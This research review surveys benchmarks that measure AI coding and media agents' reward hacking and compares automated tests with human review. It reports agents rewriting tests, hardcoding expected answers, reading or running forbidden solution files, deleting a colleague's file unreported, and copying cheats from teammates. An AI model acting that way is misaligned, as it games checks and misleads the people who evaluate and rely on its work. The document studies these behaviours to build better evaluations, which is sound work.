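In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made coding tasks that no correct program can pass. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a function that should return 2 for some input has to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both values. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered task that the official fix or an empty patch could pass. Any pass therefore means the agent departed from the written specification.

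The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test looked wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by rewriting the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, such as recognising a test's input and returning the expected value, or counting calls so that the same input produced a different output the second time.

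Departures from the specification are easy to count, but they are not always attempts to deceive. In a real project, a test is sometimes more up to date than the description, so an agent that follows the test may be making a sensible guess, even though the instructions here ruled it out. This explanation is less plausible for the conflicting tasks, because no update to a project would require two different results from the same call. GPT-5's 54% on those tasks is therefore stronger evidence of deception than its 76%.

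Some of the cheating happened because agents had no honest way to finish. They could submit up to ten times and got a report of the failed tests after each submission. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

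### Shortcuts that an honest agent can ignore

An impossible task shows what an agent does when it cannot succeed honestly. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) instead used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of them solvable, and put the tests in a folder where the agent could read and edit them. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that only stores the visible answers should fail these hidden tests.

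On the 145 clearly stated problems, Codex with GPT-5 hardcoded answers in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 in 2.1%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro in none, although Gemini altered the test files once. The other nine problems had faulty tests. One asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition, but the test accepted only the pair 20250126 and 1. On these nine, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

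The hidden tests did not reliably detect shortcuts. Some programs that took no shortcut failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three Claude Code programs passed every hidden test even though they relied on a pattern in the tests and did not solve the general problem. Gabor and colleagues found it more useful to have a model judge the programs and a person check the flagged cases.

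*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2) on both benchmarks. Each model cheated on 78–100% of the impossible tasks and at most 2% of the EvilGenie problems. How often a model cheats can therefore depend heavily on whether the task has an honest solution.

Their own benchmark lies between these extremes. They took 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and added a folder called `admin` containing the official solution and the tests. A monitor logs every access to those files, so the benchmark doesn't need a judge. In runs without any warning, models opened the files 23% to 48% of the time, depending on the model.

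These figures count access to the folder, which is broader than cheating. Roth and colleagues say the folder's readme file marks it off limits, but the text only explains that the files are there to validate the benchmark. An agent with no further instruction broke no explicit rule by looking. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 wrote in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, and the run still counted as a hack. The figures can also undercount cheating, because the monitor misses any shortcut that doesn't involve the folder.

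### A shortcut in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) hid the shortcut in the data. An agent gets a table of numbers, writes a program that predicts one column from the others, and tries to improve the program's score on a public test set. A second test set, which the agent never sees, lacks the shortcut.

In one of the three tasks, several rows come from the same source, such as one customer. The value to predict is

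y = (part predictable from the features) + (offset of that source) + noise,

and the three parts contribute about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variation. A model that uses only the features can explain at most 40%. A program that looks up the source's average in the training data also captures most of the offset, so it can approach 80% on the public test, where the same sources appear again. The hidden test has new sources, and the lookup is useless there. The second task contains near-copies of test rows in the training data, and the third has labels produced by coin flips, so that no method can honestly beat 50%.

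Seven agents made 180 runs each, and two model judges examined 1,258 of them, using the hidden scores as evidence. On average, the judges classed 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the repeated sources, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%, but more than half of Kimi K2.5's runs recorded no experiments.

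The 57.1% figure covers more than runs that knowingly broke a rule, because the judges were told to also count ordinary optimisation that happened to settle on a misleading measure. In half of the runs, the agent was told to get the best score and not to use the test labels, but no instruction prohibited looking up a source's average. A shop that wants to predict its existing customers' spending would want that lookup. For those runs, the result is better evidence that agents fail to check whether a score will hold up on new data than that they knowingly break rules.

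### Gaps that are not shortcuts, and harder tasks

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, planted nothing. They gave agents 30 large programs to write, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests of the same features in combination. Their measure is the difference between two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

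Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap was often large. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length.

In one unmistakable case of a shortcut, Codex was asked to write a compiler but instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

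Such exploits were rare, however. More often, features worked alone but not in combination, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because it failed on queries that used several features. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, which is too broad a use of the term. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap came from unintentional errors that the visible tests missed. A gap shows that the visible tests don't cover the specification well enough, but someone still has to read an agent's code to find out whether it took a shortcut.

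Thaman copied the layout of common test set-ups, with metadata and grading scripts where the agent could find them, and didn't plant exploits either. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The share was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning. Both are finished models, so other differences in their training may also have contributed to the gap.

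Thaman then made the tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the two Claude models went from zero to 1.8% and 1.2%. Those last two increases are too small to mean much individually, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be chance. Roth and colleagues also found that agents opened the forbidden folder more often on harder tasks. A checker that seems safe on short, easy briefs may therefore be exploited more often on a long edit.

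### Why instructions worked in some studies and not in others

The easiest countermeasure is to tell the agent not to cheat. Prasad and colleagues found that this lowered their rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a much larger effect when they tested 22 models on 23 Cybench security tasks. Models tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs with no instruction against it, 18.6% with a plain instruction and 8.5% with the strictest one.

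Six models appear in both studies. Their average rate fell from 67% to 59% in BaitBench and from 28% to 5% on the security tasks. The choice of models is therefore not the main reason for the difference between the studies, although the harnesses also differed.

What the instructions prohibited is a more likely explanation.

| Study | What the strictest wording prohibited | Rate with the loosest wording | Rate with the strictest |
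|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, GPT-5 on conflicting contest problems | Shaping the code to pass a flawed test; the agent must stop and explain | 92% | 1% |
| Roth and colleagues, five models | Reading the `admin` folder | 36% | 4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, 22 models | Searching for published solutions, reading answer files or grading files, and similar acts | 33.0% | 8.5% |
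| Prasad and colleagues, seven agents | Keeping any result that depends on leakage, duplication or another benchmark-specific shortcut | 60.2% | 54.0% |

An agent can tell in advance whether a command will open a folder or search for a published solution, but to obey the rule in BaitBench, it has to work out why its score improved, decide that the reason is illegitimate, and discard its best result. The rest of the task discouraged this, because the instructions told the agent to keep each change that improved the score and to continue until time ran out.

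Failure to recognise the shortcut explains only some of the reward hacking. Among runs classed as reward hacking under both wordings, the warning raised the share in which the agent openly questioned the method's validity but submitted the result anyway from 9.7% to 26.5%. These runs are the clearest evidence in BaitBench of a broken rule, but there are far fewer of them than the headline figure suggests.

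Roth and colleagues varied the clarity of the boundary directly, with five wordings for the same 89 tasks.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | "There may be an information leak" | Solution and test files banned | `admin` folder banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
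| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

(The column headings paraphrase the instructions.) For four of the five models, even the vaguest warning roughly halved the shortcut rate, and an explicit ban nearly eliminated it. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored the vague warnings and often broke the explicit ban. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that a ban on reading the files still allowed it to run them.

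Roth and colleagues point out that the vague warning is the realistic case, because a designer cannot name a shortcut that nobody has found yet. Banning a specific shortcut may also push agents towards others. In the security study, the strictest wording cut runs with a suspicious web search from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent probed its own environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20, even though the wording banned that too.

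That study's strictest wording also announced that the run was monitored and threatened automatic failure, so its results mix the effect of a clear rule with the effect of a threat. The `admin` folder results suggest that a clear rule alone is enough for most models, since those instructions contained no threat. The runs without an instruction did not limit web searches, so some of the "cheating" there was permitted tool use. Kouremetis and colleagues also ran each combination of model, task and wording only once, and warn that a difference of four tasks or fewer for a single model may be due to chance.

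Their figures do show how an open shortcut can distort a comparison. Without an instruction, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 10 of the 23 tasks, but only 2 of GPT-5.4's passes were free of cheating, compared with 9 of Gemini's. CAISI points out that loopholes penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

Wording can also make agents more likely to take a shortcut. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code to satisfy it. Working alone, 7% did so anyway. When they were also told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 (44%) did, although the sentence did not permit them to break the rule.

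### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid came across the sentence about accepted code while studying teams. In groups of 4 and 16 agents that shared a file of their past submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. The teams' instructions contained the sentence, which explains why their rate differed from that of agents working alone. The first-round rate is therefore no evidence of imitation.

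From the second round on, agents could copy cheats that had worked, because the file listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and labelled it as accepted or rejected. Vaid reports causal evidence that cheating spreads through groups of agents. An evaluator who lets agents read one another's work therefore cannot treat their runs as independent, because one successful shortcut may raise the cheating rate for the whole group.

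### Differences between current models

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

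A gap that wide is unlikely to be noise, but a rate of 0.8% is based on very few cases, so the order among the best models is uncertain. The developer's name is also a poor guide to a model's rate, since Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon. The definition of cheating is broad. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The single percentage combines harm to colleagues like this with copied answers, which only mislead a grader.

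Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with more at stake. That may be right, but rankings of models by how much they cheat do not carry over reliably even between coding tests. Of the four models Roth and colleagues ran on several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 opened the `admin` folder most often but cheated least on the impossible tasks.

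### What a planted shortcut could look like in a media task

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software tasks, with some from data analysis and computer security. None of the experiments asked an agent to edit a video or photo for a client, so their rates are not reliable estimates for creative work. Their designs could be adapted to test it, though.

For an impossible brief, suppose the kettle company supplies a 64-second voice-over and asks for it uncut and at its original speed, but the brief also states that the checker accepts only 60-second videos. An agent that follows the company's request will deliver a 64-second video or report the conflict. An agent that passes must have cut the recording, sped it up or deceived the checker, and a program can detect which by comparing the soundtrack with the original. A second brief with a 58-second voice-over would show whether the agent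 can do the job when the requirements don't conflict.

The count is valid only if the brief's requirements are impossible to meet together. A brief that asks for a calm mood and at least 40 cuts doesn't qualify, because a skilled editor might manage both. The evaluator should also record whether the agent mentioned the conflict. Editors often trim a voice-over to fit a slot, so it matters whether an agent that does this tells the client or just reports the job as finished.

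A researcher could copy the `admin` folder design by leaving a finished advertisement in a folder marked for reviewers only. File access logs would be weaker evidence here than in a coding task, because media programs may open every file in a folder to make previews. Instead of relying on logs, the researcher could give the planted advertisement a shot that is absent from the supplied footage. If that shot appears in the agent's video, the agent has used the planted file.

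SpecBench's split between single features and combinations could also be applied to media tasks. The visible checks might test that the kettle appears, that the voice-over is complete and that the video lasts a minute, while a hidden check tests whether the kettle is pouring when the voice-over mentions pouring. An agent that failed only the hidden check might have taken a shortcut or edited badly.

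## What human reviewers say of work that passed

A hidden check is still a program, so it measures only the properties its designers thought of. A professional who looks at the finished work can object to flaws that nobody thought to test for. When professionals reject work that passed its tests, the agent may have taken a shortcut, or it may have worked honestly towards a measure that leaves out part of what the client wants. These problems need different fixes, because closing a loophole won't improve a dull video that the agent made honestly.

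The artifact alone often does not show whether an agent took a shortcut, so the most informative studies also searched the traces for copying or hid the tests to keep agents from tailoring their work to them.

### Agents' videos beside professional edits

Gupta and colleagues showed all 863 videos that agents delivered in Timeline-Bench to professional editors. Each video appeared beside the reference edit for the same task, in random order, with one line about the project's audience and purpose. The editors did not see the brief or learn which agent had made a video. They had to play both versions to the end, with sound, before saying which they would choose for the project. Three editors judged each pair. The editors marked 7 of the 2,589 judgments as impossible to make, which left 2,582.

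The editors chose the reference edit in 83.5% of these judgments and the agent's video in 11.1%, and had no meaningful preference in the rest. The most successful agent, GPT-6 Astra with written editing advice, won or tied 24.4% of the time, and about a third of those results were ties. Qwen 3.8 Max won or tied 4.0% of the time.

A video can lose to a professional edit and still be good enough to publish, so these figures do not show that five in six videos were unusable. Of the 43 editors, 31 reported three years of experience or less. The 863 videos also include 176 that had failed some other test, so the 83.5% does not describe only work that passed.

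In the benchmark's own results, agents passed every test of format, content and the brief's explicit requirements in 687 of the 896 runs, but 562 of those runs then failed the quality test, which Gupta and colleagues built from the editors' votes. Without the quality test, the success rate would have been 77% instead of 14%.

Shortcuts explain little of this difference. The traces show that no agent retrieved a reference edit, and the content tests had already rejected videos that were mostly frozen, silent or looped. Most of these agents seem to have edited the footage as asked and produced videos that editors liked less.

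### What the editors missed

Editors could add a note about what most influenced them. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the notes into categories, and a second model's categories for 150 of them mostly matched (kappa 0.84). The table covers the 1,101 notes in which editors explained why they preferred the reference edit. A note can mention several things, each a strength of the reference or a problem in the agent's video.

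| What the note mentions | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Overall polish | 53% |
| Shot selection | 34% |
| Text and graphics | 32% |
| Transitions and effects | 29% |
| Story and structure | 28% |
| Sound design | 23% |
| Colour | 20% |
| Pacing | 18% |
| Audio defects | 8% |
| Repeated footage | 7% |

The editors named a strength of the reference edit in 95% of these notes, but named a problem in the agent's video in only 44%. More tests for defects would therefore miss most of what the editors cared about.

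Editors' notes on stronger agents' rejected videos are also less likely to name something a content test could catch, such as an audio glitch. Among notes on rejected videos, 10% name such a fault for the six agents that editors rated highest, compared with 19% for the three weakest coding agents and 28% for the agent that worked in DaVinci Resolve. One editor complained that "Action!" was still audible in that agent's video.

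Pace is easier to measure. Agents changed shots 0.72 times as often as the reference edits did, and their longest static shot lasted 1.5 times as long. Each halving of the cutting rate below the reference lowered an agent's win-or-tie rate by about 6.6 percentage points, while editors did not penalise faster cutting. A test that required a minimum number of cuts would be subject to Goodhart's law, since an agent could pass it by chopping a dull video into shorter pieces.

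Agents did comparatively well on story. When editors ticked reasons, they ticked story and assembly 84% of the time if they preferred the agent's video and 72% if they rejected it. They ticked graphics 35% of the time if they preferred the agent's video and 55% if they rejected it.

### Turning votes into a quality test

Editors cannot watch every future submission, so Gupta and colleagues used the editors' votes to calibrate a panel of three model judges. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash can process the video and its soundtrack directly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 receive one still per second and four measurements: cuts per minute, the longest static stretch, loudness and the share of the video that is silent.

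Each judge scores one video at a time, without seeing the other version. It gives an overall mark from 1 to 10 and separate marks for story, pacing, picture, sound and graphics, which combine as

judge's score = overall mark + 0.2 × average of the five separate marks.

Some judges give higher or more widely spread marks than others. To put them on one scale, Gupta and colleagues subtract each judge's average over all 919 videos in the study and divide by that judge's standard deviation, a measure of how much its scores vary. The panel score P is the average of the three results. An agent's video passes if

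P(agent's video) − P(reference edit) ≥ t,

where t is a margin for the collection that the task belongs to.

The editors' votes determine t. If the agents won or tied 20% of the votes in a collection of 100 pairs, Gupta and colleagues would rank the pairs by the difference in panel score and set t so that the top 20 pass. The fitted margins were between 0.21 and 0.52 for three of the four collections and 1.54 for the fourth, which consists of short portrait videos with captions.

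All four margins are positive, so an agent's video must score higher than the reference with the panel to count as its equal. Without this correction, the panel would have been too generous to agents, like the judges that passed photo edits at half strength. The correction was largest for the portrait videos, at roughly two points on the ten-point scale. In that collection, graphics mattered in 91% of the judgments for which editors ticked reasons, so the panel may be particularly lenient about graphics.

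Gupta and colleagues refitted the margins for each agent without that agent's own votes, so that those votes could not influence its result. The resulting success rates put the 16 agents in nearly the same order as the editors did (rank correlation 0.93, where 1 is an identical order). Each agent's success rate differed from its rate with the editors by 3.0 percentage points on average and 7.2 at most. The rates are close partly because the fitting matches pass rates to votes. The similar order is better evidence of agreement, because almost the same margins applied to every agent.

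### Why the panel should not grade one video

On individual videos, the panel agreed much less with the majority of editors, with a kappa of 0.15. One editor agreed with the majority of the others about as much, with a kappa of 0.14. A judge that always chose the reference edit would match 83.5% of the votes but have a kappa of zero.

A panel can rank agents well and still be poor on single videos because averaging cancels much of the noise. If one judgment has reliability R₁, the average of k independent judgments has reliability

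Rₖ = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, published in 1910. Gupta and colleagues estimate R₁ at 0.63 for an agent's win-or-tie rate over all its videos with one editor per video, which gives a reliability of 0.84 with three. Reliability is lower for a single video because there are far fewer judgments to average. If we use the agreement of 0.10 between single judgments as a rough R₁, three editors reach a reliability of only 0.25, and reaching 0.8 would take about 36 editors.

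That also means the kappa of 0.15 may understate the panel's ability, though these votes can't show by how much. A majority of three editors is an unreliable standard for a single video, so even a judge that perfectly matched the average editor's taste would often disagree with that majority.

The kettle company therefore should not accept or reject an individual advertisement based on this panel's verdict. Half of the videos that failed the quality test came within 0.82 standard deviations of the margin, or about one point out of ten. Lowering every margin by 0.1 would make 27 more runs succeed but would hardly change the order of the agents. The panel also does not reliably show which briefs are difficult, since the correlation between its pass rates per task and the editors' is only 0.32.

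The panel is suited to comparing agents over the full set of tasks, but even then it can detect only fairly large differences. With one run on each of 56 tasks, an agent's success rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. A company judging a single video can ask several editors, or ask narrower questions that people answer more consistently, such as whether the product's name is legible.

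### Code that passed its tests but was not fit to merge

Software has firmer tests than video, but reviewers find a similar gap. In an open-source project, maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the official code. They want a change to work, but also to follow the project's style, include its own tests and documentation, and leave the rest of the program intact.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared automated tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and found none that could be merged as it stood. Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that repairing the passing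 changes would take 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours.

Four passing changes are too few to estimate a rate, and METR's reviewers did not maintain these projects. The study still helps separate the two explanations, because cheating cannot account for its result. The agent never saw the tests, so it could not write code to fit them, and METR excluded several runs in which it found the human developer's solution on GitHub. Problems with style and documentation were also about as common in changes that failed the tests as in those that passed.

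In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

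The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so they are imprecise judges too. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its corrected score is 50%. Even after the correction, about half of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Across all tasks, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, or 35 points without the correction.

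The maintainers rejected some patches for being verbose or breaking the project's conventions, which the tests do not measure. Other patches had more serious faults. They damaged unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, so they should have failed even a test of whether the code worked. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any passing patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable, but the resulting scores were still roughly half the test scores.

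Copied fixes are unlikely to have caused this gap. An agent that copied the official fix would submit the same code as the human developer, and maintainers should accept it about as often. Copying would therefore make the gap look smaller.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rate of one half may not hold for current models.

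### Benchmarks that rely on human graders

Some benchmarks avoid the gap by having people judge the work. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, including film and video editing. Experts in each occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on just under half of the tasks.

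The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, product renderings, architectural plans and audio work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the agent's files for each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good.

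Scores have risen quickly. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page from November reports 41.3% for that model, and *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. They add that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean a model can do a whole job.

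Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This figure means little because almost every project failed, even though it sounds far better than the video editors' agreement. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree on about 95% of them. The early failures may well have been obvious, since Scale Labs describes much of the work as childlike or incomplete. Agreement measured on current models would be much more informative, because random verdicts would match only about half the time at a success rate of 41.3%.

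Human grading is also slow and expensive. Evaluating a new agent on the Remote Labor Index takes about 700 verdicts from people who can inspect 3D models and layered design files. In Timeline-Bench, the editors had to watch two complete videos for each judgment. At about a minute per video, that comes to nearly 90 hours in total. Running the agents also costs money. In its July evaluation, the Center for AI Safety, which developed the Remote Labor Index with Scale, allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5.

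The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge. The judge, built from a frontier agent, opens both sets of files and inspects them as a client would. The Center set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate, then ran it on two newer models.

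| Models | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a correlation of 0.90, but it overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two to three. A plausible reason is that newer models make work that looks better at first glance, so their failures are harder to spot than those in the calibration set. Timeline-Bench could develop the same problem, because Gupta and colleagues tested their margins only on agents from the same period and have frozen them for future submissions. GDPval's automated grader has a smaller weakness. OpenAI reports that it agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

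Partial scores can also make work look better than it is. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their research organisation's own work, including graphic design. The leading models met about two thirds of the rubric. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up with newer models, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six tested met the standard for employees.

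In most of the failures that Scale Labs recorded on the Remote Labor Index, the agent seems to have made an honest attempt at the work. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%; a project could have both. They found technical problems such as corrupt or empty files in 17.6%, which might come from a crash or from an agent relying on nobody opening the files.

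One project contains a clear shortcut. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block without textures. Someone who looked only at the picture could have accepted it, but a reviewer who opened the 3D file would see that the picture was not rendered from it.

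## Designing checks that require the work

An automatic checker can compare a video with its brief, a picture with its project file, or a finished edit with the footage the agent received, much as a reviewer could check the bathroom picture against its 3D model. Each comparison blocks some shortcuts but not others. Each can also reject good work if the designer assumed there was only one way to do the job.

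### Four layers of tests for a video

In Timeline-Bench, a run succeeds only if its video passes four kinds of test. Four delivery tests check that the file exists and that its video stream, length and soundtrack match the brief. Six content tests, the same for every task, reject videos that are broken or padded. Each task also has between one and six brief tests, 180 in all, which check explicit requirements in the brief, such as using the supplied voice-over. For the quality test, the panel of model judges calibrated on editors' votes compares the video with a professional edit.

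The content tests are simple measurements with fixed limits.

| Content test | What it measures | Fails above |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly silent | Share of the running time without sound (a missing soundtrack also fails) | 50% |
| Mostly frozen | Share of the running time with a frozen picture | 60% |
| Repeated footage | Length of footage shown more than once | 1 second |
| Dead air | Longest silence inside the video | 5 seconds |
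| Channel imbalance | Difference in level between left and right | 6 decibels |
| Cut-off faces | Share of the frames with a face in which the frame edge cuts a face | 30% |

These tests should reject the first three kettle videos and pass the fourth, the opposite of what the format checker described at the start did.

| Submission | Delivery | Content | Brief | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: black and silent | Pass | Fail (silent and frozen throughout) | Fail (no voice-over) | – |
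| B: one shot shown six times | Pass | Fail (repeated footage) | Pass, if the shot shows the kettle in use | – |
| C: sound but dull | Pass | Pass | Pass | Should fail |
| D: good edit at 23.976 frames per second | Pass | Pass | Pass | Should pass |

D passes the delivery tests because they compare the file with the brief, which does not mention a frame rate. Only C's rejection depends on the quality test, but D could still fail that test by chance because the panel is unreliable on single videos.

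The content tests caught failures that the brief tests missed. Gupta and colleagues report that 762 of the 863 delivered videos passed every brief test, but only 687 passed the delivery, content and brief tests together. So 75 videos met every explicit requirement but failed a delivery or content test. At most six of those failed a delivery test, so at least 69 failed only on content.

An agent that knew the limits could stay just under them. A 60-second video may freeze for 36 seconds and be silent for 30, as long as no silence lasts more than five. A slow zoom into a photograph would probably count as neither frozen nor repeated, so an agent could fill the whole minute with them. Gupta and colleagues would struggle to tighten the limit on frozen pictures, because one of their tasks is the travel commercial made mostly from photographs, where held stills are part of the style. The limit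 on repetition is stricter, and a trailer that returned to its opening shot for two seconds at the end would fail, even if the idea worked well. All 56 professional edits pass the content tests, so the limits suit these tasks, but another benchmark would have to set its own.

Most of the brief tests, 153 of them, are also programs. Code matches the video's frames and sound against the supplied clips, reads any on-screen text and transcribes the speech. Each test then checks one fact, such as whether a required line is spoken or whether scenes appear in the required order. For each of the other 27, three model judges answer a narrow question about something visible, and two matching answers decide the result. The questions never concern quality, and a judge may answer that it cannot tell.

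### Rendering the edit again

Timeline-Bench tests only the finished video, whereas GoldiBench, by Yang and colleagues, scores the project file. Its 500 tasks use five open-source programs: darktable and RawTherapee for photographs, GIMP for general image editing, Inkscape for drawings and Blender for 3D scenes. The evaluator reads the agent's settings from the saved project, renders them again in the same program, and compares the new picture with the target.

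In two of the three versions of each task, the agent can see the target picture but not the settings that produced it. The obvious shortcut is to paste the target into the project. An exported file made that way would match perfectly, but the evaluator does not use an exported file. A project also fails if it imports pixels, changes the picture's geometry or uses a tool outside the permitted list. The same rule would stop an image generator like the one that did so well on the hard Photoshop tasks.

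The comparison uses ΔE, the perceived colour difference given by CIEDE2000, averaged over the picture. A difference of about 1 is roughly the smallest that people notice. The score relates the remaining difference to the original one:

closeness = 1 − ΔE(result, target) / ΔE(start, target).

The closeness score is 1 for an exact match, 0 for an untouched picture, and negative for an edit that moves away from the target. To pass, an edit needs a closeness of at least 0.75 and a remaining color difference (ΔE) of at most 4.

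| ΔE from start to target | ΔE remaining | Closeness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | Fail: only half the change is done |
| 10 | 2 | 0.80 | Pass |
| 20 | 5 | 0.75 | Fail: close enough in proportion, but 5 exceeds 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.80 | Pass |

The remaining difference may not exceed 4 or a quarter of the starting difference, whichever is smaller. The two limits are equal when the starting difference is 16. The median starting difference is between 7.7 and 13.4, depending on the program, so the quarter limit is usually the stricter one. Without it, the limit of 4 would also accept 34% of the edits made at half or one and a half times the right strength.

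The evaluator reads the settings but does not grade them. Any permitted combination that comes close enough to the target passes, even if it looks nothing like the hidden one.

Each task has three versions, which help to explain why an agent fails. One gives the agent the tools and their values, another the tools and the target picture, and the third only the target. When the agents wrote their settings as a program, every model with at least 4 billion parameters passed 99–100% of the tasks with the values supplied. Without the values, the best model, GPT-6.1, passed 19%. Its low score therefore has little to do with the file format or the renderer. It could apply an edit correctly but could not tell how strong the edit should be.

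Trial and error is still possible, so the benchmark gives agents that write a program only four renders and shows them each result but not its score. A random search that was given its distance from the target passed 3–6% of the tasks with four renders, and 26% of the RawTherapee tasks with 64. GPT-6.1 rose from 19% to 62% when Yang and colleagues made it use all four renders and gave it the distance after each one. About three quarters of that gain came from having to use all four, which a careful editor would do anyway. If a designer reported the score and allowed unlimited attempts, the benchmark would measure persistence as much as judgement.

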